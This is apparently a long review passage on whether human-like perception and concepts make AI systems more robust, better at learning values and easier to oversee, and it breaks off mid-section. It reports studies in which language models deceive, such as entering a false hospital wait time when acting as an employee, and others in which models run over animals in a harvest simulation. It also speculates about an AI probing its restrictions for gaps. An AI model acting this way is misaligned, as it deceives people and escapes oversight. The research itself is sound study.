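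Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At a budget of 1/255, the best neural predictor was how closely a model matched V2 responses to natural-looking textures. Two sets of cue-conflict tests for shape bias also still correlated positively with robustness at this budget. Benchmarks that used fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations. At the smallest budget, models were more robust if their accuracy, like people's, fell when an object's outline was broken up or rearranged.

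The colour scale on Hoak and colleagues' chart of correlations runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, though they call these benchmarks strong predictors. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance in the models' rankings, but it is still larger than chance would produce. If 105 benchmarks were unrelated to robustness across 144 independent models, the largest correlation would be about 0.23.

A more serious problem is that some of the 144 models had adversarial training, and the study doesn't analyse them separately. Adversarial training makes a network robust and can also increase its shape bias, so it could produce a correlation between the two even if shape bias does nothing for robustness. Suppose a tenth of the models had adversarial training and were all equally robust, while the rest were all equally fragile. If the adversarially trained models also had shape scores 1.5 standard deviations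 higher on average, the rank correlation between shape score and robustness would be about 0.37, even though shape bias made no difference within either group.

The same doubt applies to Hoak and colleagues' map of the models, which places models with similar alignment scores close together. Fragile models were scattered across the map, while robust ones formed a tight cluster. They infer that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness and that developers could train for it. But the cluster could also arise because adversarial training pushes different networks towards a common solution, and there is separate evidence that it does. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) measured how similarly pairs of networks sort the same pictures. Adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.69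 with one another, despite their different architectures, and much lower correlations with ordinary networks.

Repeating the analysis on models without adversarial training would help settle the question, but most of the ordinary networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested were too fragile for such a comparison to show much. Shared causes of human-likeness and robustness also make the 491-model study of human similarity judgments harder to interpret.

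### Stronger models and less relevant attacks

An average alignment score gives little information about what an attacker has to change in a picture. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured these changes directly for 283 networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a map of the parts that people had marked as useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or the wheels of a car. For each network and photograph, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's label. The average size of that change is the network's tolerance. They also calculated the rank correlation between the change and the human map, which shows how closely the attack matched the parts that people had marked.

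As ImageNet accuracy rose, networks tolerated attacks better (correlation 0.70), but successful attacks matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network, a large transformer with 89.6% accuracy, scored −0.15 against the human maps, so attacks on it fell slightly more on parts that people ignore. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy, scored 0.38. Nearly every network either tolerated attacks or was vulnerable in places that matter to people, but not both. Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception, combining high tolerance with a moderate match to the human maps, but their accuracy was low.

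Networks became more tolerant while relying on features that matter less to people. If human-like perception were the main source of tolerance, the two should have risen together. The tolerance figures are upper limits, because the search took only three gradient steps and could have missed smaller changes that fool a network. But the trend was about as strong when Linsley and colleagues measured the largest change to any pixel instead of the total change. A very small test with Carlini and Wagner's attack also gave similar results.

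They then trained 14 networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that adds the human maps to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\| z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+ \right\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer, and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ shrinks both maps to several sizes, so they must match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ puts them on a common scale, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The last term penalizes large weights.

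Harmonized networks avoided the trade-off. A harmonized ResNet-50 had an average tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. The gain in tolerance is more informative than this match, because the loss does not directly reward tolerance, while attacks follow the same gradients that training had fitted to human maps. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later workshop version of the work by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reports that adversarial training and harmonization both ease the trade-off, but that only harmonized models keep their ImageNet accuracy.

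Linsley and colleagues also argue that attacks on human-relevant parts of an image would be less dangerous because they would affect people too. But the location of the changes doesn't show that people would be affected, because a change can lie entirely on a monkey's face and still be too faint for anyone to see.

### Resistance to false claims about a picture

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines robustness to misleading text rather than altered images. The researchers tested 12 openly available vision-language models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. They gave each model 6,400 false claims about photographs, such as that a clearly visible dog wasn't there. If the model disagreed, they pressed harder in a second message. They also measured how well each model's image encoder predicted fMRI responses in the visual cortex of eight people.

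Overall neural predictivity had no significant relation to how often a model gave in. For early visual cortex alone, the correlation was −0.441, so models with more brain-like early vision gave in somewhat less often. Shah and colleagues call this link reliable because its 95% confidence interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, excludes zero. But in their permutation test, which shuffles the models' scores at random, a correlation at least this negative appeared 7.1% of the time. The result is borderline, and it was the strongest correlation among the six regions tested. The researchers also tested each region against five kinds of false claim, and one of the 30 combinations reached the usual threshold for significance. Chance alone would produce one or two if the tests were independent.

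The measure of manipulation is also flawed because every claim was false. A model could score as completely gullible by always answering "agree", or as completely resistant by always answering "disagree", without using the picture at all. SmolVLM-500M accepted 3.7% of the claims and its smaller sibling, SmolVLM-256M, accepted 98.6%, although their scores for early visual cortex were close (0.350 and 0.329). Two other models from one family, with 1.6 and 8 billion parameters, had identical figures at every stage of the test. These results probably have more to do with how developers trained the models to answer questions than with how the models process images. A convincing test would also include true claims, and would vary an encoder's similarity to the brain while keeping the rest of the model the same.

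### Pictures that divide robust classifiers

The second claim, that robust models are more human-like, faces its hardest test in the work of Reznik and colleagues. They took four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and generated pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. If $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to category $A$ for picture $x$, and $f_2(B \mid x)$ the probability that the second gives to category $B$, the search minimised

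$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

This sum is near zero only when the first classifier's probability for $A$ and the second's for $B$ are both near 1. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image-generating network, instead of changing pixels, so each picture contained something like an object. It also used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients couldn't affect it.

The team used eight categories, including lion, golden retriever and race car. They had three pictures for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, or 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, choosing between the two categories and rating their confidence, so every picture received ten judgments.

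Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority vote of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design fixes the classifiers' average at 50%, but one could have scored far higher if others had scored lower. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of answers, far more than any classifier matched with real participants.

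The classifiers also often disagreed with people on clear pictures. When all ten participants gave the same answer, the classifiers matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The classifiers matched 48.0% to 52.6% of the answers that people called certain, while other people's majority vote matched more than 92%. The two convolutional networks did show a weak link with people once the analysis took confidence into account, scoring 0.102 and 0.148 on a scale from −1 to 1.

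The 17 RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer estimate of the general gap. Their agreement with individual people averaged 67.3%, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2% across models, compared with 81.3% between two people. Within this group, more robust models did not agree with people more, but a modest trend would be hard to detect among only 17 models that are all highly ranked.

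The comparison still favours people in one respect, because the search looked for pictures that divide classifiers, and nobody can yet run the same search for pictures that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have peculiar weaknesses that such a search would expose. All the classifiers in the study were also adversarially trained, so the results show that robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories, but not whether robust models are closer to people than ordinary ones are.

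### How far a small-change guarantee reaches

Adversarial training can produce this outcome because it constrains a model only close to the photographs it trains on. The classifiers in the study had trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest such change has an L2 norm of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 6.1$$

The protected zone around a photograph therefore extends less than 5% of the way to another typical ImageNet picture, which is about 130 away. Even perfect robustness within that zone would not show whether a model is robust beyond it.

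Suppose a straight line of pictures leads from a photograph of a lion, at position 0, to one of a golden retriever, at position 130. A robust classifier has to answer "lion" up to about 6 and "retriever" from about 124, but may switch anywhere in between. If one classifier switches at 30, another at 100 and a person at 65, all three are perfectly robust near both photographs. A search for disagreements between the two classifiers will find pictures between 30 and 100, where the first answers "retriever" and the second "lion". The person agrees with the second classifier up to 65 and with the first after that, so each classifier matches the person half the time, as in the experiment.

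People judged these in-between pictures consistently, so the classifiers had a standard to match. Reznik and colleagues suggest training models on what pictures of each category look like, as well as on which label belongs to which picture, because the models would then learn something about images far from any training photograph. On small images, such models have predicted people's choices better than ordinary classifiers have, but it isn't clear whether the advantage would hold for categories as varied as ImageNet's.

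Inside the protected zone, the danger is that a model ignores changes that people notice, which researchers call excessive invariance. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the picture changes enough for people to give it a new label while the model keeps the old one. Adversarial training can encourage this error because it trains the model to keep the original label after every change within the budget, including any that alter what people see. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right that one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fits its label, a model that scored 100% on that test would be making this error on those pictures.

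A larger budget makes this conflict worse, while a smaller one leaves the model unprotected against more harmful changes. No single budget suits both a faint pattern spread over the whole picture and a small change to one important detail, such as the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. For this reason, Reznik and colleagues say adversarial training addresses the problem only in a narrow sense, and they cite a 2020 critique by Tramèr and colleagues.

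### Pictures that a model can't tell apart

Researchers can also look for excessive invariance without limiting how much a picture may change, by finding very different pictures that a model represents in the same way. These are called model metamers, after physically different lights that people see as the same colour. If a model is insensitive to the same differences as people, its metamers should look alike to people too.

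Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, started from an image of random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal response matched its response to a chosen photograph. If $g$ is the network's response, $x_t$ the photograph and $x$ the picture under adjustment, they minimised

$$\frac{\|g(x_t) - g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2} + \lambda R(x)$$

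In the basic version, $R$ is zero, so the search only has to match the network's response. People then judged whether the result looked more like the photograph or the noise the search had started from. They chose the photograph 5.3% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one. Choosing between a photograph and noise is easy, so the team also asked people to match each result to one of three similar photographs. People matched 97% of the adversarially trained network's results correctly.

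That very large effect favours robust models, but it depends on where the search ends. When Nanda and colleagues chose $R$ to reward pictures that look different from the photograph, they found metamers with almost no resemblance to it for every model, including the adversarially trained ones. They measured the difference with LPIPS, which attackers can fool, but their examples do look nothing like the originals. Robust models therefore ignore some differences that are obvious to people, although an undirected search mostly finds differences that people also ignore. When the team instead chose $R$ to favour natural-looking pictures, even standard networks appeared somewhat human-like. The choice of $R$ explains why earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about the same kinds of network.

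A 2023 study by Feather and colleagues also linked robustness to human-likeness: according to Qian and colleagues, it found that people recognised metamers more easily when they came from robust models. Reznik and colleagues add that people's recognition of a model's metamers closely tracked recognition by other models. So when people can't recognise a metamer, other models usually can't either. Much of the mismatch between a model and people is therefore specific to that model.

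An earlier study by Golan and colleagues used small images that a robust model and an ordinary one classified differently, and here too people's judgments tended to match the robust model's. Together with the metamer results, this is good evidence that adversarial training removes some of the differences between networks and people. Reznik and colleagues show that many differences remain even when both models in a pair are robust.

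### Conflicting results from brain recordings

Evidence from brain recordings is less consistent for robust models. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, compared standard CLIP with versions adversarially trained at 2/255 or 4/255. They trained a simple decoder to predict each model's representation of a picture from fMRI scans of a person looking at it, then used the prediction to identify the picture from a set. The best robust version improved first-choice accuracy by 13% relative to standard CLIP.

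A representation can be easier to predict just because it is simpler, so this result alone doesn't show that the robust models are more brain-like. But Bok and colleagues also compared the similarity structure of the scans with that of each model, without using a decoder, and the robust versions again matched better.

Qian and colleagues found no such benefit in monkeys. They used recordings of V4 and IT neurons from two animals that viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the combination of neural responses that best separated the two. This combination gives each picture a position on a line from "clearly a car" to "clearly a plane". They did the same with each network's internal activity and correlated the two sets of positions, after correcting for noise. A high correlation means that the same cars tend to fall nearer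 the plane end of the line for both the monkey and the network.

The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. Forty-three ordinary networks had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys, and nine adversarially trained ones averaged 0.27. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70), and training on larger datasets didn't increase similarity.

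These results may not contradict each other. Bok and colleagues compared the overall arrangement of pictures, whereas Qian and colleagues looked only at the information that separates categories. Adversarial training could improve the overall match by removing patterns the brain doesn't respond to, yet leave the network's categories as unlike the brain's as before. The studies also used different species and kinds of model, and two monkeys with about 100 recorded neurons each are a small sample.

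### Whether the scores are too blunt

Current alignment scores may be too crude to show that human-like perception brings robustness, even if it does. Several studies support this concern. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI scans of ten people watching short videos. Models with very different designs and training data got nearly the same scores for most brain regions. On one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

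Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Activity in one person's V1 predicts activity in another person's V1 well and in more distant regions less well, and this profile is consistent across people. A model that resembles V1 should produce the same profile. No model matched the human profile as closely as people matched each other, and some models with the highest ordinary scores did badly. A model that predicts V1 and much later regions equally well may be useful for predicting brain activity without working much like any of those regions.

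Nakamura and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of the same network that predicted responses in a single brain region almost equally well. In 23 of 29 such pairs, the two versions differed more in what they captured of the brain's response than nine out of ten comparable pairs of human brains did. Behavioural scores can also mislead. Qian and colleagues reanalysed a well-known error-consistency dataset and found that the usual way of converting a network's 1,000 ImageNet outputs into a few everyday categories made networks favour the same answers, so their errors looked more alike than they were.

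Noise in the scores can't by itself be hiding a strong relationship. Random error reduces the variance a score explains in proportion to the score's reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise. If neural averages had a reliability of only one half, the 9.4% that Hoak and colleagues found at the smallest budget would correspond to about 19% for a perfect measure. The 2.9% at 1/255 would become about 6%, and the behavioural figure would still be close to zero.

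The scores may instead measure the wrong thing, in which case the weak correlations are little evidence about real human-likeness. This is the better version of the reply, but it also undermines much of the case for brain-like networks, which rests on the same kinds of score. If it is right, stricter measures should reveal a link between human-likeness and robustness, and so far they haven't. The main comparisons in the two fMRI critiques are not between robust and ordinary models. Qian and colleagues did make that comparison, using a measure that ignores everything irrelevant to the task, and found robust networks no closer to the brain.

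## Whether sharing human concepts helps AI systems learn human values

Human-like perception might also make AI safer by helping a system learn what people want. Fort's analogy between vision and values is about how hard both are to copy, so it doesn't settle whether copying one helps with the other.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that sharing human concepts helps AI systems learn human values. They give the example of a household robot whose owner scolds it for stealing candy. The owner also wants it to avoid other acts the owner would consider similar, before it has tried them. If the robot groups actions as its owner does, one scolding teaches it to avoid the whole group. If it groups them by the objects involved, it may stop stealing candy but keep stealing other things. A learner with human-like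 groupings should therefore need fewer corrections and do less harm while it learns.

### How a rebuke carries over to new actions

Wynn and colleagues represent a learner's groupings as a matrix $K$ that lists how similar it takes each pair of known actions to be. They keep the similarities fixed, so feedback changes only the learner's estimates of how good each action is. If $y$ is the list of ratings for the known actions and $k_*$ lists the new action's similarity to each of them, the predicted rating is

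$$\hat{y} = k_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

With two known actions, this becomes

$$\hat{y} = \frac{k_1(y_1 - c\,y_2) + k_2(y_2 - c\,y_1)}{1 - c^2}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the new action's similarities to the two known ones, $c$ is the similarity between those two, and every action has a similarity of 1 to itself.

Suppose the owner has rated stealing candy from a shop −2 and giving candy to a friend +2, and that $c$ is 0. The new action is taking money from a friend's purse. A person might assign it a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.1 to the gift, which predicts a rating of −1.4. A robot that groups actions by who is involved might assign similarities of 0.2 and 0.7, which predicts +1.0. This robot would take the money even though it has stored both ratings correctly.

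A mistake about the similarity between the two known actions does less damage. If $c$ is 0.2 and the person's other similarities stay the same, the predicted value of the new action is −1.75, which is still clearly bad. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues show that errors in the similarities between known and new actions generally matter more than errors in the similarities among known actions. They also show that predictions get steadily worse as the learner's similarities move away from the person's, whereas the channel argument for similarity judgments predicted a U-shaped curve.

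However, this theory measures error against the rating predicted from the person's own similarity judgments, not against the person's actual rating. It assumes that people give similar ratings to actions they find similar. That may not always be true, since people could find two actions similar just because both take place in a taxi.

### Simulated agents and fifty described actions

Wynn and colleagues first ran more than 2,300 simulations with 50 imaginary actions, each with a morality score from −3 to 3. They calculated the correct similarities between actions from these scores, then corrupted them by giving some actions random scores. Across three kinds of learner, more accurate similarities went with higher average morality (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75) and fewer immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80). Agents with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a simple learner that treated every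 action separately. Because the correct similarities came from the same scores the agents had to learn, these simulations test the mathematics, not whether human similarity judgments help.

For a test with human data, the team wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from a dataset of ethical judgments. They include refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and buying a nice cup of coffee. Two hundred people judged how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten "values", with 20 people per value. The values included moral ones, such as fairness and compassion, and non-moral ones, such as enjoyability, difficulty and effect on popularity.

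The agents used similarity scores from 20 language models. Sixteen of these models turn a text into a list of numbers, and the team compared the lists to get the scores. The other four, all GPT models, rated each pair directly. None of the models was very human-like. The correlations between their scores and people's similarity judgments ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

In each run, an agent spent 1,000 steps learning about 25 of the actions. At every step it chose one of ten actions and received a slightly noisy version of that action's human rating. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. The team repeated this 100 times per language model and counted any action rated below 50 as bad. The table shows, for six of the ten values, how the results correlated with the human-likeness of the similarities.

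| Value | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

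On new actions, agents with more human-like similarities chose better for nine of the ten values. For difficulty, the correlation was in the opposite direction, but Wynn and colleagues treat it as not significant and suggest that people differ too much in what they find difficult. The results also supported the prediction about old and new actions. For morality, the average rating on new actions correlated at 0.77 with human-likeness across old–new pairs, but at only 0.50 with human-likeness among the old actions.

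The evidence that better-aligned agents do less harm while learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, these agents took more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that many of these actions scored just below 50, and that the better-aligned agents took far fewer severely bad ones. The agents' higher average ratings support this explanation, but it also means the number of bad actions is a poor measure of harm.

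The reported p-values are also too low. A correlation as small as 0.13 can have a p-value below 0.0001 only if each of about 2,000 runs counts as a separate observation, but all those runs share 20 sets of similarities. The language models differ in general quality too, which could affect both human-likeness and performance. Another experiment avoids this problem by gradually blending each model's similarities with the human ones. Performance improved for every model, which is the study's best evidence that human similarity judgments themselves help.

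Even agents that used human similarity judgments learned some values poorly. On new actions, they made about 18 bad choices in 1,000 when learning morality, but 410 when learning compassion. Wynn and colleagues therefore call alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)".

As a control, the researchers had agents learn the number of characters in each description, which has no human meaning. Agents with similarities based on length made 31 bad choices while learning this, compared with 72 for agents with human similarities. While learning morality, the length-based agents made 594 bad choices and the agents with human similarities made 38. Human-like similarities therefore help most when agents are learning something human. On new descriptions, though, the length-based agents did slightly worse even at the length task, which the team attributes to how the 50 actions happened to be split.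 Length is also a weak baseline for learning morality. A system that grouped actions by who gets hurt, and how badly, might organise them quite differently from people and still learn morality faster.

The team also had nine chat models play a text version of the game. Each model read its past choices and their ratings before choosing again. Human-likeness correlated only weakly with the average rating (0.10) and the number of immoral actions (−0.16). Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action per run, so there was little left to improve. Their developers had already trained them extensively on human preferences.

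### Working out what someone wants from what they do

People also show what they value by how they act. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from someone's behaviour the rewards that would explain it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that this inference goes wrong when the program assumes that the person understands the situation as fully as it does. If someone stands in a bicycle lane without realising what it is, the program may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

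They propose that the program should infer two things together from the observed path $\zeta$. One is the person's reward $R$, and the other is $\tilde{T}$, the person's simplified picture of how the situation works:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, which is unlocked. If she doesn't know it's unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and a naive observer concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

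The researchers turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls have notches that a person can walk through but may not notice. In the hardest case, the person prefers pink but hasn't noticed the notches. They go to pink in the one maze with an open path to it, and to yellow in the other two.

Suppose that people who can see a way to both goals choose the one they like less 10% of the time. An observer who assumes that this person knows about the notches gives the three choices a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if they prefer pink and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if they prefer yellow, which favors yellow by nine to one. If the person hasn't noticed the notches, only the first choice is evidence of their preference, and its probability is 0.9 if they prefer pink and 0.1 if they prefer yellow. An observer who initially considers all four combinations of preference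 and awareness equally likely ends up 83% confident that the person prefers pink.

Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the paths from four cases like this. At least 98% correctly identified the preferred goal in each of the three easier cases, and 70% did in the hardest one. The program that inferred both things also got the hardest case right, while the program that inferred only rewards chose the wrong goal with high confidence. Across the four cases, the first program's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and the second program's had a correlation of 0.76, although four cases are too few for either figure to be precise.

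Whether concept alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment, as the title claims, depends on what "alignment" means. The successful program had to account for the possibility that the person had missed the notches, but it didn't have to miss them itself. If it had, it could not have shown the person the way to the pink goal. The experiment therefore supports building systems that can model human concepts, not limiting systems to those concepts. The modelling was also easy, because the researchers told the program in advance which feature people might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless such features.

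*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and machines can't agree on values if they divide up the world differently. Its example is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. The child and an adult may then disagree about what a fair share is, even if both want to be fair. But the adult can understand the child's mistake without making it, so the example also shows the value of modelling someone else's concepts. The paper also warns that a model whose representations correspond to people's may not use the concepts as people do.

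### Value training in current language models

Language models learn from so much human writing that they may acquire human moral concepts without special effort. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they do, and that during initial training they learn to separate moral categories much as people do.

The evidence on how models arrange these categories is less clear. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined small open models using Moral Foundations Theory, which describes human moral judgment in terms of six categories (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The models represented the six as distinct but related. According to the theory, the first three should cluster because they protect individuals, and the last three because they bind groups together. The study found no sign of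 this division, and the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, combined a category from each cluster. But there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two sets of three, so even a perfect match with the theory could not have been statistically significant.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested something close to Wynn's prediction: whether the similarity of two values predicts how training on one affects the other. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. They then trained four open models on one value at a time, using two common training methods, and measured the effect on the others in scenarios where two values conflict. If a model follows a value in a share $a$ of the scenarios before training and a larger share $a'$ afterwards, the transfer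 is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%, so $G$ is 0.5. If the share falls, the change is divided by $a$ instead.

The similarity of the values' written descriptions barely predicted this transfer (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted it much better (0.45). The highest possible correlation for this kind of measure was about 0.89. Internal similarity also predicted how well models kept following a set of six values after the researchers inserted into the conversation a reply that violated them (0.43, against 0.12 for the descriptions).

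These results support the idea that how a lesson spreads depends on what the learner treats as similar. But the study doesn't compare what the model treats as similar with what people do. The descriptions are a rough guide to which values a human reader would expect to go together, and they were almost useless for predicting how training on one value affected others. If people's own expectations are no better, developers will have trouble foreseeing what else changes when they train a model on one value. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. More human-like concepts might make such side effects easier to foresee, but testing this would require changing how human-like a model's concepts are and repeating the training.

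### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Wynn and colleagues built their agents to maximise human ratings. Their study therefore shows that human-like similarities make values easier to learn, not that they lead a system to adopt those values.

A good understanding of what people care about is as useful for exploiting them as for serving them. In the prediction formula, if every rating changes sign, every prediction does too. The learner with human-like similarities that predicted −1.4 for taking money from a purse would predict +1.4 if the learner's owner reversed the ratings to reward theft. It would generalise from stealing candy to stealing purses as efficiently as it would otherwise have learned to avoid both.

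An old objection in AI safety is that a system can understand human values without caring about them, often summed up as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Recent tests of language models show a version of this problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, had Claude and GPT models write 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral norm brings some advantage, then tested other models on them. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. If the average is below 30, the hospital gets a bonus that will pay for three jobs, including hers. When asked what Dana should do, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose to report the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

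This model took an action it had called wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. The two questions differed slightly, because the model could reason before giving its judgment but had to choose its action by replying with a single letter. Versions of the scenarios without the pressure used the same two answer formats, yet the model contradicted itself less often in those.

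The most informative comparison is between two models built from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Meta's version, trained further to follow instructions, showed the gap between judgment and action. A version that the research institute Ai2 trained with its own method, Tulu 3, showed no detectable gap on the test. Both had acquired the same moral concepts from their initial training, so the later training must have caused the difference.

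Asking the models to think about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their judgments, but it mostly pushed them towards whatever rule the scenario stated. In a separate set of scenarios where following the rule would harm someone who isn't present, the same request still moved two of the three models tested towards the rule.

Other studies also find that models' conduct differs from their stated values. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial differences in six language models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) covers 4,941 scenarios and reports that the gap persists even when models reason explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. Reasoning helped in one study but failed to close the gap in another, so it can't be relied on to turn good moral judgment into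 good conduct.

### What shared concepts make easier

The usual reply to the objection separates specifying the right goal from getting a system to pursue it. Shared concepts help with the first. If a system has roughly the human concept of harm, its developers may be able to refer to it with a word. Otherwise they have to spell out everything that counts as harm, and they will leave things out. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* takes up this point after the release of GPT-4, which seemed to follow people's directions within moral limits. The post argues that specifying human values may be easier than earlier pessimists thought, which is a separate matter from making an AI care about those values. It doesn't claim that the pessimists expected AI to misunderstand human values.

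*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both the objection and the reply. Nine language models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. In one version, the instructions said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, without defining morality or saying that it covered animals. Five of six models that reason before answering then ran over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that instruction, all six ran over at least 84%.

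The word "moral" was therefore enough to make most of these models spare animals, which is consistent with the reply. But the models had the same concept without the word and hardly acted on it, which fits the objection. In its written reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 called a pig "a living creature" with the word and "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" without it. The models often called the task a game, so these figures may not show what they would do with a real tractor.

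The instruction was also fragile and incomplete. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised the share of animals run over from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the same amount of neutral text had no such effect. The instruction protected animals but did not significantly reduce how much of a neighbour's corn the models took. A single word can point to a human concept, but it may not cover everything its writer had in mind.

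Shared concepts might also help with the second task. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current training methods will give AI systems inhuman drives that lead to disaster. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it. But language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training, and he thinks this makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes because they had no such concept until recently. The two versions of Llama 3.1 suggest that having the concepts early makes good conduct possible but doesn't guarantee it.

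Carlsmith also doubts that safe motives have to be especially human-like. In his view, an AI doesn't need perfect values if it reliably follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though it is fooled by adversarial examples that don't fool people. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

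The comparison with classifiers is reassuring mainly about natural shift, not about attacks. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals of its own might look for actions that its restrictions don't quite rule out. It would then be searching for gaps in its restrictions as an attacker searches for inputs that fool a classifier, so good behaviour in ordinary situations would be weak evidence that the restrictions would hold.

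## Human oversight when people and machines make the same mistakes

Restrictions on an AI system can fail, so developers also want people to watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Human-like perception could make this easier, because an overseer who sees a situation much as the machine does can guess what it will do next and recognise an error as it happens. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model whose errors resemble people's is more predictable and easier to interpret. An overseer may not suspect a problem when an input means one thing to a person and another to a machine.

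Their study measured how similar the errors are but didn't test whether that similarity helps people predict a model. The argument is plausible, but people can also predict errors that they don't share. Zhou and Firestone's participants often correctly guessed which label a machine would give a picture, and a driver can learn that her car's camera fails in low sun even if she can still see well. Predictability may therefore depend more on whether errors are regular and familiar than on whether they are human-like.

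### What a checker adds

The argument against human-like perception starts from the premise that a person checking a machine adds safety only when the machine is wrong and the person is right.

Suppose a person and a machine each get 10% of cases wrong, and each case has two possible answers. If both are wrong on a share $q$ of the cases, they disagree on $2(0.1 - q)$ of them, so their observed agreement is $0.8 + 2q$. Independent errors would give an agreement of 0.82. Error consistency, the measure of shared mistakes introduced earlier, is then

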